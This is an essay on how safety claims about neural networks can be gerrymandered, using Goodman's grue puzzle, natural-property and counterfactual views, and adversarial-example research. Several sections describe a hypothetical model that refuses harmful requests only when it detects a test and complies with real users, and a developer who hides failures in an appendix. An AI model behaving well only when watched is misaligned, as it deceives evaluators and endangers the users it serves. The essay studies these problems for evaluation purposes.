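# Genuine and gerrymandered safety properties of neural networks

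## What a safety claim says, and how its conditions can make it true

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a training procedure has adjusted using examples. No programmer writes down the rules it follows, so the people who build, buy or regulate these systems want general statements about what a network will and won't do, such as that a chatbot refuses to help make weapons or that a flight controller keeps clear of other aircraft. These statements are safety claims. Almost every safety claim carries a condition, because almost no network behaves well on everything, and someone who can choose the condition after seeing the results can make nearly any claim true. Similarly, a political party that draws district boundaries once it knows how people vote can win most of the seats with a minority of the votes, which is called gerrymandering.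 A safety claim is gerrymandered if it is true only because somebody drew its condition to fit the known results. It is hard to say what a genuine property has that a gerrymandered one lacks, and philosophers have long worked on a closely related question.

### The form of a claim

Mathematically, a neural network is a function. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) defines it as a graph of simple operations that together turn one list of numbers into another. The smallest example in the book doubles its input, adds one and replaces a negative result with zero, so f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1). A classifier of handwritten digits is also a function, with 784 inputs, one per pixel, and one output per label. A chatbot is a function from text to text if the random choices it makes in picking words are fixed.

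Ideally one would prove that the network computes the right function. Albarghouthi calls this unrealistic, since nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, and that is why people train networks for the job at all. They have to settle for partial properties, which take the form

for all x, if C(x) then R(f(x)).

Here C is the condition and R is the requirement. (Verification researchers, who try to prove such statements by computation, call them the "precondition" and "postcondition".) Suppose the network labels a picture c as a 7. The condition might be that each pixel of x differs from the same pixel of c by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the requirement might be that the network also labels x as a 7. A single picture that meets the condition but gets another label is a counterexample and makes the claim false.

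A claim of this form can use any condition C. Albarghouthi gives a toy program that adds one to its input, with the claim that whenever x is at most 0.1, the output is at most 1. The claim is false, because 0.1 gives 1.1. Changing the condition to "x is at most 0" makes it true without changing the program. We can do the same for any network and any requirement R by defining C(x) as R(f(x)). The claim then reads "for all x, if R(f(x)) then R(f(x))", which no network could violate. If the network meets the requirement even once, the claim also covers at least one real case. For example, a chatbot that explains bomb-making to every second person who asks still satisfies the claim that it is safe on the requests it refuses.

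This trivially true condition has legitimate uses. Computer scientists who verify ordinary programs call it the weakest precondition, which *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (2025) defines as the most general condition that guarantees the postcondition. For networks, it is usually called the preimage, the set of all inputs that the network maps into a given set of outputs. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) seek it in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* because a map of the inputs that lead to unsafe outputs helps engineers debug a network and lets a robot switch to a fallback before it enters a bad region.

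Computing the exact set is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as counting every solution of a large logic puzzle, and *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) still treats it as infeasible in general. The software in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) can approximate the set. It takes an already trained network and a requirement, and can return a region in which every input provably meets the requirement. Deliberately fitting a condition to a fixed network in this way is honest as long as people report the region as a finding. It becomes an abuse when they emphasize the requirement and play down the region.

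### Ten thousand requests

Someone who only wants a safety claim with no recorded failures can write it from a list of test results, without knowing the preimage. Suppose a developer sends a model 10,000 harmful requests, and it refuses 9,400 and complies with 600. The claim that the model refuses every harmful request is false. The claim the developer can make instead depends on which requests the model complied with.

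Suppose a model fails to refuse 600 of the harmful requests in a test, and these are exactly the requests that were not in English. The developer then claims only that the model refuses harmful requests in English. Suppose instead that the 600 failures are scattered. They include a question about poisons and a request for a fraudulent email, and for each failure the model refused nearly identical requests. The developer lists the 600 requests in an appendix and claims that the model refuses every harmful request that isn't in the appendix.

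Each of these claims is supported by 9,400 tests with no failures, but hardly anyone would rely on the one with the appendix, for reasons that need careful explanation.

Choosing a condition after seeing the results can't be the whole fault, since the developer chose the English condition that way too. Marzari and colleagues also fit their regions to results they have already seen. They cut the input space into boxes and keep those in which every sampled point met the requirement. Because a box may pass only because few points fell inside it, they draw fresh points from doubtful boxes and discard a box if any of its points fail. The number of fresh points needed is ln(δ)/ln(R), where R is the share of the box that must meet the requirement and δ is the tolerated chance of error. Checking that 99% of a box meets the requirement, with 99% confidence, takes 459 points. A condition found by looking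 at the data can therefore be trusted if it passes a check on fresh data. The English claim could plausibly pass such a check, but the appendix claim almost certainly couldn't, because a new request from the same source usually won't be in the appendix, and about six in a hundred such requests will get through.

The developer can then lengthen the appendix, a move that philosophers of science have discussed extensively. Most laws outside basic physics have exceptions. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, take the rule that prices rise when demand rises and supply stays the same. As stated, the rule is very probably false, so one adds "so long as no natural disasters interfere with the market", and then further exceptions. The list may never end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) gives the example of "birds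 can fly", which still faces exceptions after any finite number of exclusions. One could instead write "unless something interferes", but then the law risks becoming empty, since it seems to mean only that the rule holds except when it doesn't.

Lange (2002), in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, thinks such hedges can be perfectly meaningful and offers a usable test. People must be able to justify their view that the condition holds in a given case without first finding out how the case came out. His example of a hedge that fails this test comes from a runner, Jones, who says he can run a four-minute mile except on a muddy track, or with a hurt leg, or something like that. Jones then fails on a good track in good health, and pleads that the race took place on the third Sunday in March. No one could have predicted that excuse from the exceptions he had listed.

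At first, the appendix does surprisingly well on Lange's test. Once it is published, anyone can look up a request without running the model, so the claim has content and can be wrong. But the developer can't say which requests the second edition will list. Earman and Roberts worry that a scientific community could quietly change what counts as interference as the data come in. Lange answers that explicit wording doesn't prevent bad faith either, because people can reinterpret explicit words too. He seems right about that, which means that the appendix's problem isn't a lack of precision.

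### Copper and third sons

Nelson Goodman's lecture *The New Riddle of Induction*, published in 1955, uses the word "lawlike" for statements that have the missing quality. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity makes it more credible that other pieces do, but finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't make it more credible that the other men are. The statements "all copper conducts electricity" and "all men in this room are third sons" have the same grammatical form, and both might be true. Goodman calls the first lawlike and the second accidental, and holds that only lawlike statements gain support from their instances.

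The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) adds a second mark of a lawlike generalisation, which is that it supports counterfactuals. If the thing in my hand were copper, it would conduct electricity. But even if every man in this room is a third son, there is no reason to think that another man would have been one if he had walked in. A safety claim should have both marks, because users will mostly send a model requests that nobody has examined, and a lawlike generalisation supports conclusions about those requests. Goodman notes that a lawlike generalisation can still be false. The English claim may be lawlike and still fail on a request in English verse.

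Another of Goodman's examples fits the appendix even better. He joins three unrelated claims into one statement: 8497 is prime, the far side of the moon is flat, and Elizabeth I was crowned on a Tuesday. Confirming that 8497 is prime leaves less of the statement to check, but it doesn't make the moon any likelier to be flat. The 9,400 refusals bear on the appendix claim in much the same way. They support the claim that the model refuses about 94 harmful requests in 100. But for the claim that it refuses *every* request outside the appendix, each refusal settles its own case and provides almost no evidence about the rest.

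Real evaluations have the same gap in a less exaggerated form. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that one can describe the ability behind a good score on a legal test as "general legal reasoning", "answering questions about a supplied text", or "recognizing patterns in questions drawn from familiar sources". These descriptions agree on every scored item. They diverge when a lawyer asks for a memo that needs current law and a live search, and more questions of the old type may never reveal which description is right. Reynolds also recalls that sellers of legal research tools advertised that the tools' design kept them free of hallucinations, or invented statements. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The sellers could have made their claim true by limiting it to the queries on which the tools don't hallucinate, but buyers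 would probably have had little reason to pay for that.

### Fitted claims and conditional behaviour

In all these cases, the claimant changes the condition and leaves the system as it is. The system's own behaviour can also produce a clean record and a worthless claim. Suppose the developer says, without qualification, that the model refuses every harmful request, and the model passes all 10,000 tests. But it refuses only when a request looks like part of a test, and complies when the request seems to come from an ordinary user. This is conditional behaviour, meaning that the network's behaviour changes with a feature of the input or setting that should make no difference. The claim is false, even though it is short, natural and general. The developer did not tailor it to fit the results and may fully believe it.

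A small piece of arithmetic from Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, shows how little a clean record rules out. Take functions that turn a whole number from 0 to 18 into another such number, and suppose that three observations are in: 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. The other 16 inputs are free, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. One of them is f(x) = x. Another is

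f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

keeping only the remainder on division by 19. The added product is zero at 4, at 8 and at 11, and nowhere else. At every point anyone has looked at, the two functions agree; at 0, the plain one gives 0 and the other gives 9. A network that behaves well only under test is a function of this second shape. The count doesn't show that such networks are common, since training doesn't pick functions at random. That is a question of fact, and tests on the observed points can't answer it.

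The two problems need different remedies. When a claim is fitted, it helps to ask how the claimant arrived at the condition and to try new requests. New requests may achieve nothing if the network behaves well only when tested, because they are tests too. The problems overlap in the claim that such a network "refuses harmful requests whenever someone is testing it", which is true but of little use as a claim about safety.

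### Local and non-local conditions

The condition "in English" is local, meaning that anyone can check it from the request alone. "Whenever someone is testing it" is non-local, because it refers to something outside the request. Other non-local conditions refer to a date or a list of cases. The appendix condition is also non-local, since checking it requires the appendix. Whether a condition is local may not settle whether it is honest or gerrymandered.

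A non-local condition can be reasonable, and a local one can be gerrymandered. Suppose a company runs its model behind a filter, a separate program that blocks certain requests before they reach the model, and claims safe behaviour only when the filter is on. This condition is non-local, because the text of a request doesn't reveal whether there is a filter. But it is reasonable, because an engineer can check the filter without looking at the model's answers, and can say what it does and what to expect without it. Goodman noted that mentioning a particular place or thing is little evidence against a law, because one can rewrite a good law to mention one. For example, "all grass is green" is equivalent to "all grass in London or elsewhere is green".

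Conversely, a condition can be entirely local and still be gerrymandered. Suppose the condition for an image classifier is a region of pixel values made up of thousands of small boxes, each drawn around pictures that the network happened to get right. This condition is local because a computer can decide from the pixels alone whether a picture falls inside the region. Such regions are easy to produce. Marzari and colleagues complain that an earlier method, which relied on a single decision tree, often returned a large number of fragments that were hard to interpret, and could run out of memory.

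Oddly specific numbers don't prove that a claim is gerrymandered, either. Albarghouthi recounts a well-known claim about a collision-avoidance network for aircraft. It applies when the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away, the network's own aircraft has a velocity of at least 1145 and the intruder has a velocity of at most 60. The network takes the action with the lowest score, and the claim requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1500. The idea behind these figures is that a distant, slow intruder is no cause for alarm, though to an outsider they could look reverse-engineered from the test results. Albarghouthi notes that it takes an expert on such systems to devise properties like this one.

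Hindsight, precision and locality therefore do not separate genuine safety properties from gerrymandered ones, and there are six other views on how to tell them apart. The first is that people can state a genuine property in natural terms like "English" or "green", without contrived ones like Goodman's "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. The second is that the refusals are genuine if they would have continued with a different user, date or wording. The third, from learning theory, is that it matters how short the statement is and whether anything explains it, since a condition that takes 600 entries to write down gives a far weaker bound on future errors than one that takes a word. The fourth, held by strict verifiers, is that a claim has value only over the region where somebody has proved it, however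 that region came about. The fifth is common among professional testers, who are more inclined to trust a property that has passed tests its claimant did not choose. The sixth is the sceptical view that no finite evidence can show a property to be genuine. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) takes a position close to this, arguing that a finite history of use never fixes a single rule for the cases still to come.

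## The view that a genuine property is stated in natural terms

The developer with 600 known failures could get rid of the appendix by inventing a word. If "plain" means "harmful and not among those 600 requests", the developer can claim that the model refuses every plain request. This claim is as short as the one about English and mentions no exceptions. Most people would object that "plain" is a trick word, unlike "English", and that a safety claim should use only ordinary words. Goodman invented "grue" to show how hard it is to say what makes a word ordinary without just pointing at the words we happen to like.

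### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

A stone does not have to change colour to be grue. If t, the date in the definition of "grue", is still to come, a green emerald in a museum today is grue, and so is an always-blue emerald that miners first dig up after t.

Suppose a gemologist examines thousands of emeralds before t and finds every one green. Every one is also grue, because "green" and "grue" apply to exactly the same things among those examined before t. The notebook therefore holds as many instances of "all emeralds are grue" as of "all emeralds are green", and no counterexample to either. But the two hypotheses disagree about the first emerald that anyone examines after t, which should be green on one and blue on the other. In terms of probability, both hypotheses make the notebook's contents certain, so Bayes' rule gives

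P(all green | notebook) / P(all grue | notebook) = P(all green) / P(all grue).

The gemologist started with the ratio on the right, and observing more green emeralds won't change it, so any preference for green has to come from something other than the number observed.

In a safety version, let T(x) mean that the developer tested request x before release, and S(x) that the model's response to x is safe. Call a response "test-safe" if T(x) and S(x) are both true or both false, so that a test-safe response is safe if the request was tested and unsafe otherwise. If the model passes 10,000 tests, all 10,000 responses are both safe and test-safe. For a harmful request that first arrives from a customer, "all responses are safe" predicts that the model will refuse, while "all responses are test-safe" predicts that it will comply. The 10,000 passes do not rule out that the model misbehaves on every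 untested request, though nobody would expect it to.

### Words that mention a time

The obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition refers to a date. In 1947, Rudolf Carnap called a predicate positional if its definition refers to a particular time or place, and proposed that only purely qualitative predicates are fit for induction. This rule would disqualify "grue", and by extension "test-safe" and "plain", whose definitions refer to a particular set of tests and a particular list.

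Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. He introduced a partner for "grue", called "bleen". For someone who starts with green and blue, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the definitions as:

- x is grue if someone examines x before t and x is green, or nobody does and x is blue.
- x is bleen if someone examines x before t and x is blue, or nobody does and x is green.

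For someone who grew up with grue and bleen, they are:

- x is green if someone examines x before t and x is grue, or nobody does and x is bleen.
- x is blue if someone examines x before t and x is bleen, or nobody does and x is grue.

The second pair of definitions is correct. For example, a green emerald that nobody examines before t is bleen by the first pair, and therefore green by the second. For a native speaker of the grue language, "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. The two languages have the same structure, so no rule about the form of definitions can favour one over the other.

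"Safe" and "test-safe" are related in the same way. Let "test-unsafe" mean "not test-safe". A response is then safe if the developer tested the request and the response is test-safe, or if the developer didn't test the request and the response is test-unsafe. This works because swapping "safe" and "unsafe" twice on the untested requests restores the original labels.

### Having to ask the date

Many people feel that this symmetry is illusory, and there is an argument for this view. Suppose t was the start of 2020, and you hand a speaker of the grue language an emerald today in good light. He can't tell by looking whether it is grue or bleen; he also has to know when it was first examined. An English speaker can tell that it is green just by looking. So "grue" depends on the date even for people who treat it as a basic word. Stephen Barker and Peter Achinstein made a similar point in 1960.

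A defender of Goodman can answer that this begs the question. If "grue" is basic for the other speaker, perhaps he just sees grueness, and finds it odd that English speakers can recognise green without knowing a date. But the two speakers can't both recognise their own colours by sight alone. If they could, and one called a stone "green" while the other called it "bleen", we could deduce that nobody had examined it before 2020, even though its appearance doesn't show when it was examined. One of them must need outside information, and with human eyes and ordinary stones it is the grue speaker.

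This breaks the symmetry, because "grue" is non-local in any language. But the argument only establishes which word tracks the look of a stone. It doesn't show that unexamined stones will be green too, and Goodman's puzzle is about those stones.

 

Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that Goodman needs the symmetry between grue and green to be perfect, and that it is perfect only if one rewrites the whole of science in grue-like terms. In that case the two descriptions may be the same facts in different notation. If one rewrites only the colours, other facts favour green over grue. Emeralds, for instance, owe their green mainly to traces of chromium, and chromium's effect on their colour doesn't depend on whether anyone has examined them.

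Models are less reassuring here than emeralds. A reviewer can read a response and judge whether it is safe, but needs the test log to judge whether it is test-safe, so the argument about dates works as before. But a test reaches a model as input, and test requests often look different from real ones. If every test question is multiple-choice, "safe on multiple-choice questions and unsafe elsewhere" is a condition that anyone can check from the text alone. It passes the calendar argument easily, and a network could in principle behave that way. (Frank Jackson built an answer to Goodman on this sort of dependence, asking whether the examined emeralds would have been green if nobody had examined them.)

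### Habit, evolution and the structure of the world

Goodman himself held that we prefer "green" because we have long used it, or words that cover the same things, in predictions. He called such predicates entrenched. A hypothesis has support if some known cases fit it, is violated if a known case contradicts it, and is exhausted if no unexamined cases remain. When two hypotheses conflict and have equally good records, the one with better-entrenched predicates overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it has support, is neither violated nor exhausted, and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden.

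This classifies "plain" correctly, because the word has no history. But it does not decide between "general legal reasoning" and "answering questions about a supplied text", which both fit every scored item in the legal test that Reynolds describes. Both phrases are familiar, so neither overrides the other, and Goodman would call both hypotheses nonprojectible.

The usual objection is that entrenchment may be an accident of history. A community that had always said "grue" would be as entitled to its predictions as we are to ours. Goodman largely accepted this, since he thought Hume had shown that nobody can justify induction beyond describing how we do it and refining the rules. This is uncomfortable for safety claims, because if developers quote the same benchmark for ten years, its categories become entrenched whether or not they predict anything about customers.

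W. V. Quine tried to explain why our habits are good ones. He held that people have an innate sense of similarity. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his example of an animal that, rewarded for responding to a red circle, will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without some innate sense of similarity, no creature could form a habit, because everything would seem equally like everything else. In a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine writes that natural selection presumably produced this sense, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature. Ancestors who grouped things badly would have made bad predictions about food and predators.

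However, natural selection has worked only on the past. If t is still in the future, an ancestor who tracked grue would have found the same ripe plants and left as many descendants as one who tracked green. Quine could reply that we have to use the science we have, including evolutionary biology, and that no one can start from nothing. That seems reasonable, but it gives only limited justification for trusting our innate sense of similarity, because selection fitted that sense to the things our ancestors met, which did not include neural networks. Quine also expected science to replace the innate sense with standards drawn from theory.

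David Lewis held that the difference between genuine and gerrymandered properties is objective. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he counts any class of things as a property, however gerrymandered. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties, so merely sharing properties does not make them similar. Only a few properties, the natural ones, account for real resemblance and for what things can cause. Grue is not among them, and neither is "belonging to class C" where C is a miscellaneous collection. The requests outside the appendix can fairly be described as such a collection. Naturalness comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* contrasts being made entirely of carbon dioxide molecules with the less natural property of being a cappuccino, and being electrically charged with the less natural property of being electrically charged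 and not part of a fish.

Lewis had a strong reason for wanting the distinction, because without it any theory, however long and messy, can be stated as one short axiom. If F is a predicate that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the theory is true, the axiom is "everything is F". The word "plain" does the same on a small scale. Lewis therefore proposes comparing theories only after writing their axioms in terms of perfectly natural properties, so anyone who wants to judge safety claims by their simplicity has to settle the vocabulary first.

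The view needs some way to find out which properties are natural. Lewis answers that scientists discover natural properties and laws together, as when physicists posited the quark "colours" to state the laws that involve them. But a physicist who spoke the grue language could also posit properties and laws together, and past data wouldn't refute them. The view is also hard to apply in practice, because words such as "harmful" and "refuses" are far from the properties of physics, and nobody can specify the distance precisely enough to rank two competing conditions. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* tries to rebuild Lewis's accounts of laws, reference and other topics without perfectly natural properties. Valero, in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, identifies the naturalness of a kind with its degree of projectibility. That would make the view true by definition but useless as a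 test, since one would need to know how well a predicate projects before calling it natural.

Lewis's theory can't settle whether a model that passes its tests is safe or test-safe. He thought that when two interpretations of a person fit equally well, we should prefer the one with more natural content. For example, we should credit people with wanting a long life, and not with wanting one unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. By analogy, one might credit the model with aiming at safety and not at test-safety. But Lewis's rule chooses between interpretations that agree on everything the person would do, given any evidence, whereas "safe" and "test-safe" imply different things about what the model will do next.

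### Features that people cannot see

All three answers were developed with human observers in mind. The question takes a new form for neural networks because they also sort things into classes and extend those classes to new cases, but may use different properties than we do.

The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered to make a network go wrong. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, recounts the best-known cases. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda led a network to label it a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence. Decals on a stop sign caused it to be classified as a yield sign. A man in specially printed glasses was identified as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. Many attacks designed for one network also worked on others, and often produced the same wrong label. This counts against researchers'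 first assumption, that each network had picked up random quirks of its training pictures, because attacks would then rarely work on more than one network.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offered a different explanation. Their definitions apply to a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is a function f that turns a picture x into a number. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that f tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted small change to each picture. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that ordinary photographs contain many non-robust features, that networks learn them because they help predict the label, and that attackers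 exploit them.

To test this, they used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a class at random, altered the picture slightly until an ordinary trained network assigned it to that class, and relabeled it to match. A picture that any person would call a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels. If the alterations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have scored about 10% by chance. It scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally.

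In a harsher version, they chose the new class by a fixed rule, so that all the dogs, for example, received the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible shapes would do well in training but get real photographs systematically wrong. The network they trained still scored 43.7% on real photographs. Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse and built a training set that kept mainly the robust features. Networks trained in the ordinary way on that set resisted small attacks noticeably better, though they were less accurate on natural photographs.

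Buckner reports that several groups published replies in the journal *Distill*, and that even the initially sceptical ones replicated and extended the findings. Quine had given a practical reason to trust the properties that look natural to us, but had never shown that unnatural ones can't be projectible, and Buckner concludes from the replies that networks may have found some that are. He suggests that the success of the protein-folding system AlphaFold may depend on complex patterns, spread across a whole protein chain, that no chemist could grasp at a glance.

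Later work suggests that non-robust features are less alien than they first seemed, and perhaps less useful. The definition of a non-robust feature doesn't mention people, so a feature could be fragile and still make sense to us. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features work well in ordinary training with labels but transfer poorly to other ways of training a network, so they seem more like shortcuts than real properties of the objects in the images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. The 2019 explanation therefore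 covers some attacks, while others fit the older idea that they exploit a plain defect in the network.

Buckner warns against concluding that a feature is real because it is predictive. He places artifacts between signal and noise, since they carry information but come partly from the instrument. A lens flare, for example, shows where the light was, although there was no glowing disc in the scene. Similarly, flickering sunlight in one forest on a cycling route in Germany reliably gave him a migraine aura, so the aura was a perfect sign of that forest without being part of it. To distinguish artifacts from real features, he proposes checking whether quite different networks find the same feature, and whether changing the feature changes anything else. The aura fails the second check as a feature of the forest, because treating the migraine doesn't change the forest.

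Even with these reservations, the experiment suggests that a property can be projectible without being natural to us. The fresh network learned from pictures whose labels looked like nonsense, and what it learned carried over to thousands of photographs it had never seen. These photographs came from the same collection, however, and a feature that works there may fail on pictures from another camera, much as predictions using "grue" succeed only until t. A claim stated in natural terms can also fail to project. "The network recognises pandas" uses only everyday words, and any number of ordinary photographs would support it, yet changing a photograph too slightly for us to see makes the claim false.

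A rule that safety claims must use natural terms would therefore allow the panda claim and might reject a better one. Suppose an engineer finds that a network is reliable whenever some fine-grained pattern in the pixels is strong enough. The condition would mean nothing to a regulator, but a short program could check whether any picture meets it, and new photographs could prove the claim wrong. The regulator would have good reason to ask for an explanation of the pattern, but the pattern's strangeness alone wouldn't make the claim gerrymandered.

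## The view that a genuine property would survive a change of conditions

If a claim about pandas can fail while a claim about a pattern nobody can see holds up, the wording of a claim is a poor guide to its worth. In "Grue" (1975), Frank Jackson proposed considering instead what would have happened in different circumstances. He thought that any predicate can be fit for induction in the right circumstances, and that induction goes wrong when the things in a sample have a property only because of something that sets the sample apart.

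Someone who has only seen cooked lobsters, for example, has seen only red ones. "Lobster" and "red" are natural words with long histories, but it would be a mistake to conclude that all lobsters are red. These lobsters would not have been red if nobody had cooked them, and anyone who knows this should not generalise to live ones.

### Jackson's rule

With grue, the feature that sets the sample apart is that somebody has examined it. Teaching slides from the Oxford Philosophical Society give Jackson's rule in three steps, which amount to this:

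1. Every F that anyone has examined is G.
2. If nobody had examined those Fs, they would still have been G.
3. Therefore, every F is G.

Let F be "emerald" and G be "green". Examining an emerald doesn't change its colour, so step 2 is true and the rule allows the inference. Now let G be "grue", in Jackson's simpler sense of "examined and green, or unexamined and blue". An examined green emerald is grue. If nobody had examined it, it would still have been green, and an unexamined green thing is not grue. So step 2 is false, and the rule blocks the inference.

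"Test-safe" seems to fail in the same way. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in a test. If the request had come from a customer and the developer had never tested it, the model would presumably still have refused, and the refusal would have been safe but not test-safe. This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the model would behave the same way outside the test.

### Emeroses and the appendix

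Another of Goodman's invented words, "emerose", is a problem for the rule. An emerose is either an emerald that somebody has examined or a rose that nobody has examined. Every emerose that anyone has examined is an emerald, and all of them are green. They would still have been green if nobody had examined them, so step 2 is true. The rule then lets us conclude that all emeroses are green, including every unexamined rose.

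An emerald's colour doesn't depend on whether anyone has examined it, but whether it is an emerose does, since an unexamined emerald isn't one. Jackson and Robert Pargetter therefore revised the rule in *Confirmation and the Nomological* (1980) to require that the examined things would still have been both F and G if nobody had examined them. Peter Godfrey-Smith got around the revision by redefining an emerose as any emerald, or any rose that nobody has examined. An examined emerald would then still have been a green emerose without the examination.

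A developer can create an emerose by accident. Suppose a chatbot's "supported uses" were limited to answering questions until last week, when the developer added booking travel. Nobody has tested the new use. Every supported use that anyone has tested went well, and would still have been supported and gone well without the test. Under the revised rule, the developer may conclude that the chatbot books travel safely.

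The claim that excludes the appendix of 600 failed requests also passes both versions of the rule. Let F be "harmful request outside the appendix" and G be "refused". If the developer hadn't sent one of the 9,400 requests that the model refused, that request would still be outside the appendix, and the model would still refuse it. Yet the model will fail to refuse about six in a hundred new requests. The claim depends on testing because of the 600 failures. If the developer hadn't tested one of those, it would not be in the appendix, and it would be a counterexample to the claim. The rule can't detect the removal of these failures because it covers only the cases that fit the claim.

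Random sampling would expose both tricks, because a random sample of supported uses would include some bookings, and a new random sample of harmful requests would include some that the model answers. Neth builds on this idea in *Random Emeralds*, arguing that if the sampling is random and an emerald's colour is statistically independent of when people observe it, there is reason to give "all emeralds are grue" a low probability before seeing any evidence.

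### Whether the rule assumes its own conclusion

A believer in grue can deny step 2 for green. He holds that an emerald that is green when examined would have been blue if nobody had examined it, so it would still have been grue. Adina Roskies argued in 2008 that any way of ruling this out begs the question against him.

Warren (2021), in *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, replies that this dispute is unlike Goodman's original one. Both sides accept Goodman's definitions of "green" and "grue", but they disagree about the factual question of whether a stone's colour depends on somebody looking at it. Physics, chemistry and optics give good reason to think it doesn't. People arrived at those sciences by looking for the best overall explanation of many facts, so relying on them here isn't circular.

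Christopher Dorst's version of the objection accepts all the science. Philosophers commonly judge a statement like "if nobody had examined this stone, it would have been green" by considering, among the possible situations in which nobody examined the stone, the ones most similar to the actual situation. But a speaker of the grue language, who thinks that grue things look alike, will find such a situation more similar if the stone is blue. Warren answers that a person who uses "similar" so strangely no longer means what other people mean by "would", and so isn't contradicting them.

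The reply to Roskies seems right for emeralds, but it depends on the science of colour. We have no comparable science of neural networks that shows a model's refusals don't depend on whether somebody is testing it. For some models, people disagree about whether they do.

### A white swan in the morning

*What Makes a Prediction Arbitrary?* (*Open Philosophy*, 2025) considers only the structure of the evidence, not counterfactuals. In its example, a woman on a birdwatching trip predicts that she and her friend will see a black kite if and only if Senegal win their World Cup qualifier. They see a black kite and Senegal win, so her prediction is correct, but it is arbitrary because the football had nothing to do with the birds.

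In the article, a hypothesis predicts "P if and only if Q" when it entails that statement without entailing that P and Q are both true or that both are false. The prediction is arbitrary if part of the evidence is enough to establish P but not Q, and another part is enough to establish Q but not P.

Suppose a walker hears the village clock strike ten in the morning, glimpses a swan in the distance a few minutes later, and sees on coming closer that it is white. This fits both the hypothesis that all swans are white and the hypothesis that swans are white in the morning and some other colour for the rest of the day. The second hypothesis entails that there is a white swan if and only if there is a swan in the morning. The walker can tell from a good look that there is a white swan without knowing the time, and from the clock and the distant glimpse that there is a swan in the morning without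 knowing its colour. The prediction is arbitrary because separate evidence establishes each side of it.

The plain hypothesis entails that there is a white swan in the morning if and only if there is a swan in the morning. This prediction isn't arbitrary, because any evidence that establishes that there is a white swan in the morning also establishes that there is a swan in the morning.

The same reasoning applies to "the model is safe if and only if the input is in the test set", which means that all its responses are test-safe. It entails that there is a safe response if and only if there is a tested input. But a reviewer can tell from a transcript that a response is safe without knowing where the request came from, and can tell from the test log that a request was in the test set without knowing how the model responded. The prediction is therefore arbitrary, and passing more tests won't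 change that.

The hypothesis that the model is safe on the tested inputs and unsafe on all others is arbitrary. This is a good reason not to believe it on the strength of test results, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis is false. If somebody had trained a model to behave this way, it would pass the same 10,000 tests as a model that is safe on every input, and the true description of it would still count as arbitrary. In a similar case discussed in the article, "A bird is pink if and only if it is a flamingo" is arbitrary for someone who has only seen pink flamingos. Someone who has also seen many other birds, none of them pink, has separate support for the claim that flamingos are pink and the claim that other birds aren't. Records of harmful answers to customers could similarly support the claim that the model is unsafe on untested inputs.

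The test also works poorly for claims that run in only one direction. The appendix claim covers only requests outside the appendix, so it doesn't entail that the model refuses a request if and only if the request is outside. The article seems to make this mistake when it says that "all emeroses are green" predicts that there is a non-green rose if and only if there is an observed rose. The hypothesis implies only that any non-green rose has been observed, and it allows observed roses to be green too.

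### Dimes, barometers and gas pedals

Changing a condition is one way to find out whether a property depends on it. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, builds a theory of explanation on this idea. He calls a generalisation invariant if it would still hold as other things change. But any generalisation survives some changes. If all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 were dimes, they would still have been dimes had Mars been somewhere else. Woodward therefore requires a generalisation to survive at least some interventions on the things it mentions. The generalisation about the dimes fails this requirement, because a penny put in the pocket would not become a dime.

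Woodward treats an intervention as an idealised experiment. To test whether X affects Y, one must change X in a way that can affect Y only through X and is not correlated with other causes of Y. A drug trial breaks this rule if the patients know who is getting the drug, because hope alone may help some of them recover. Woodward's other example is a barometer, whose reading falls before a storm because low air pressure causes both. Suppose someone picks high or low at random and fixes the needle there. The barometer no longer predicts storms, which shows that its reading never caused them.

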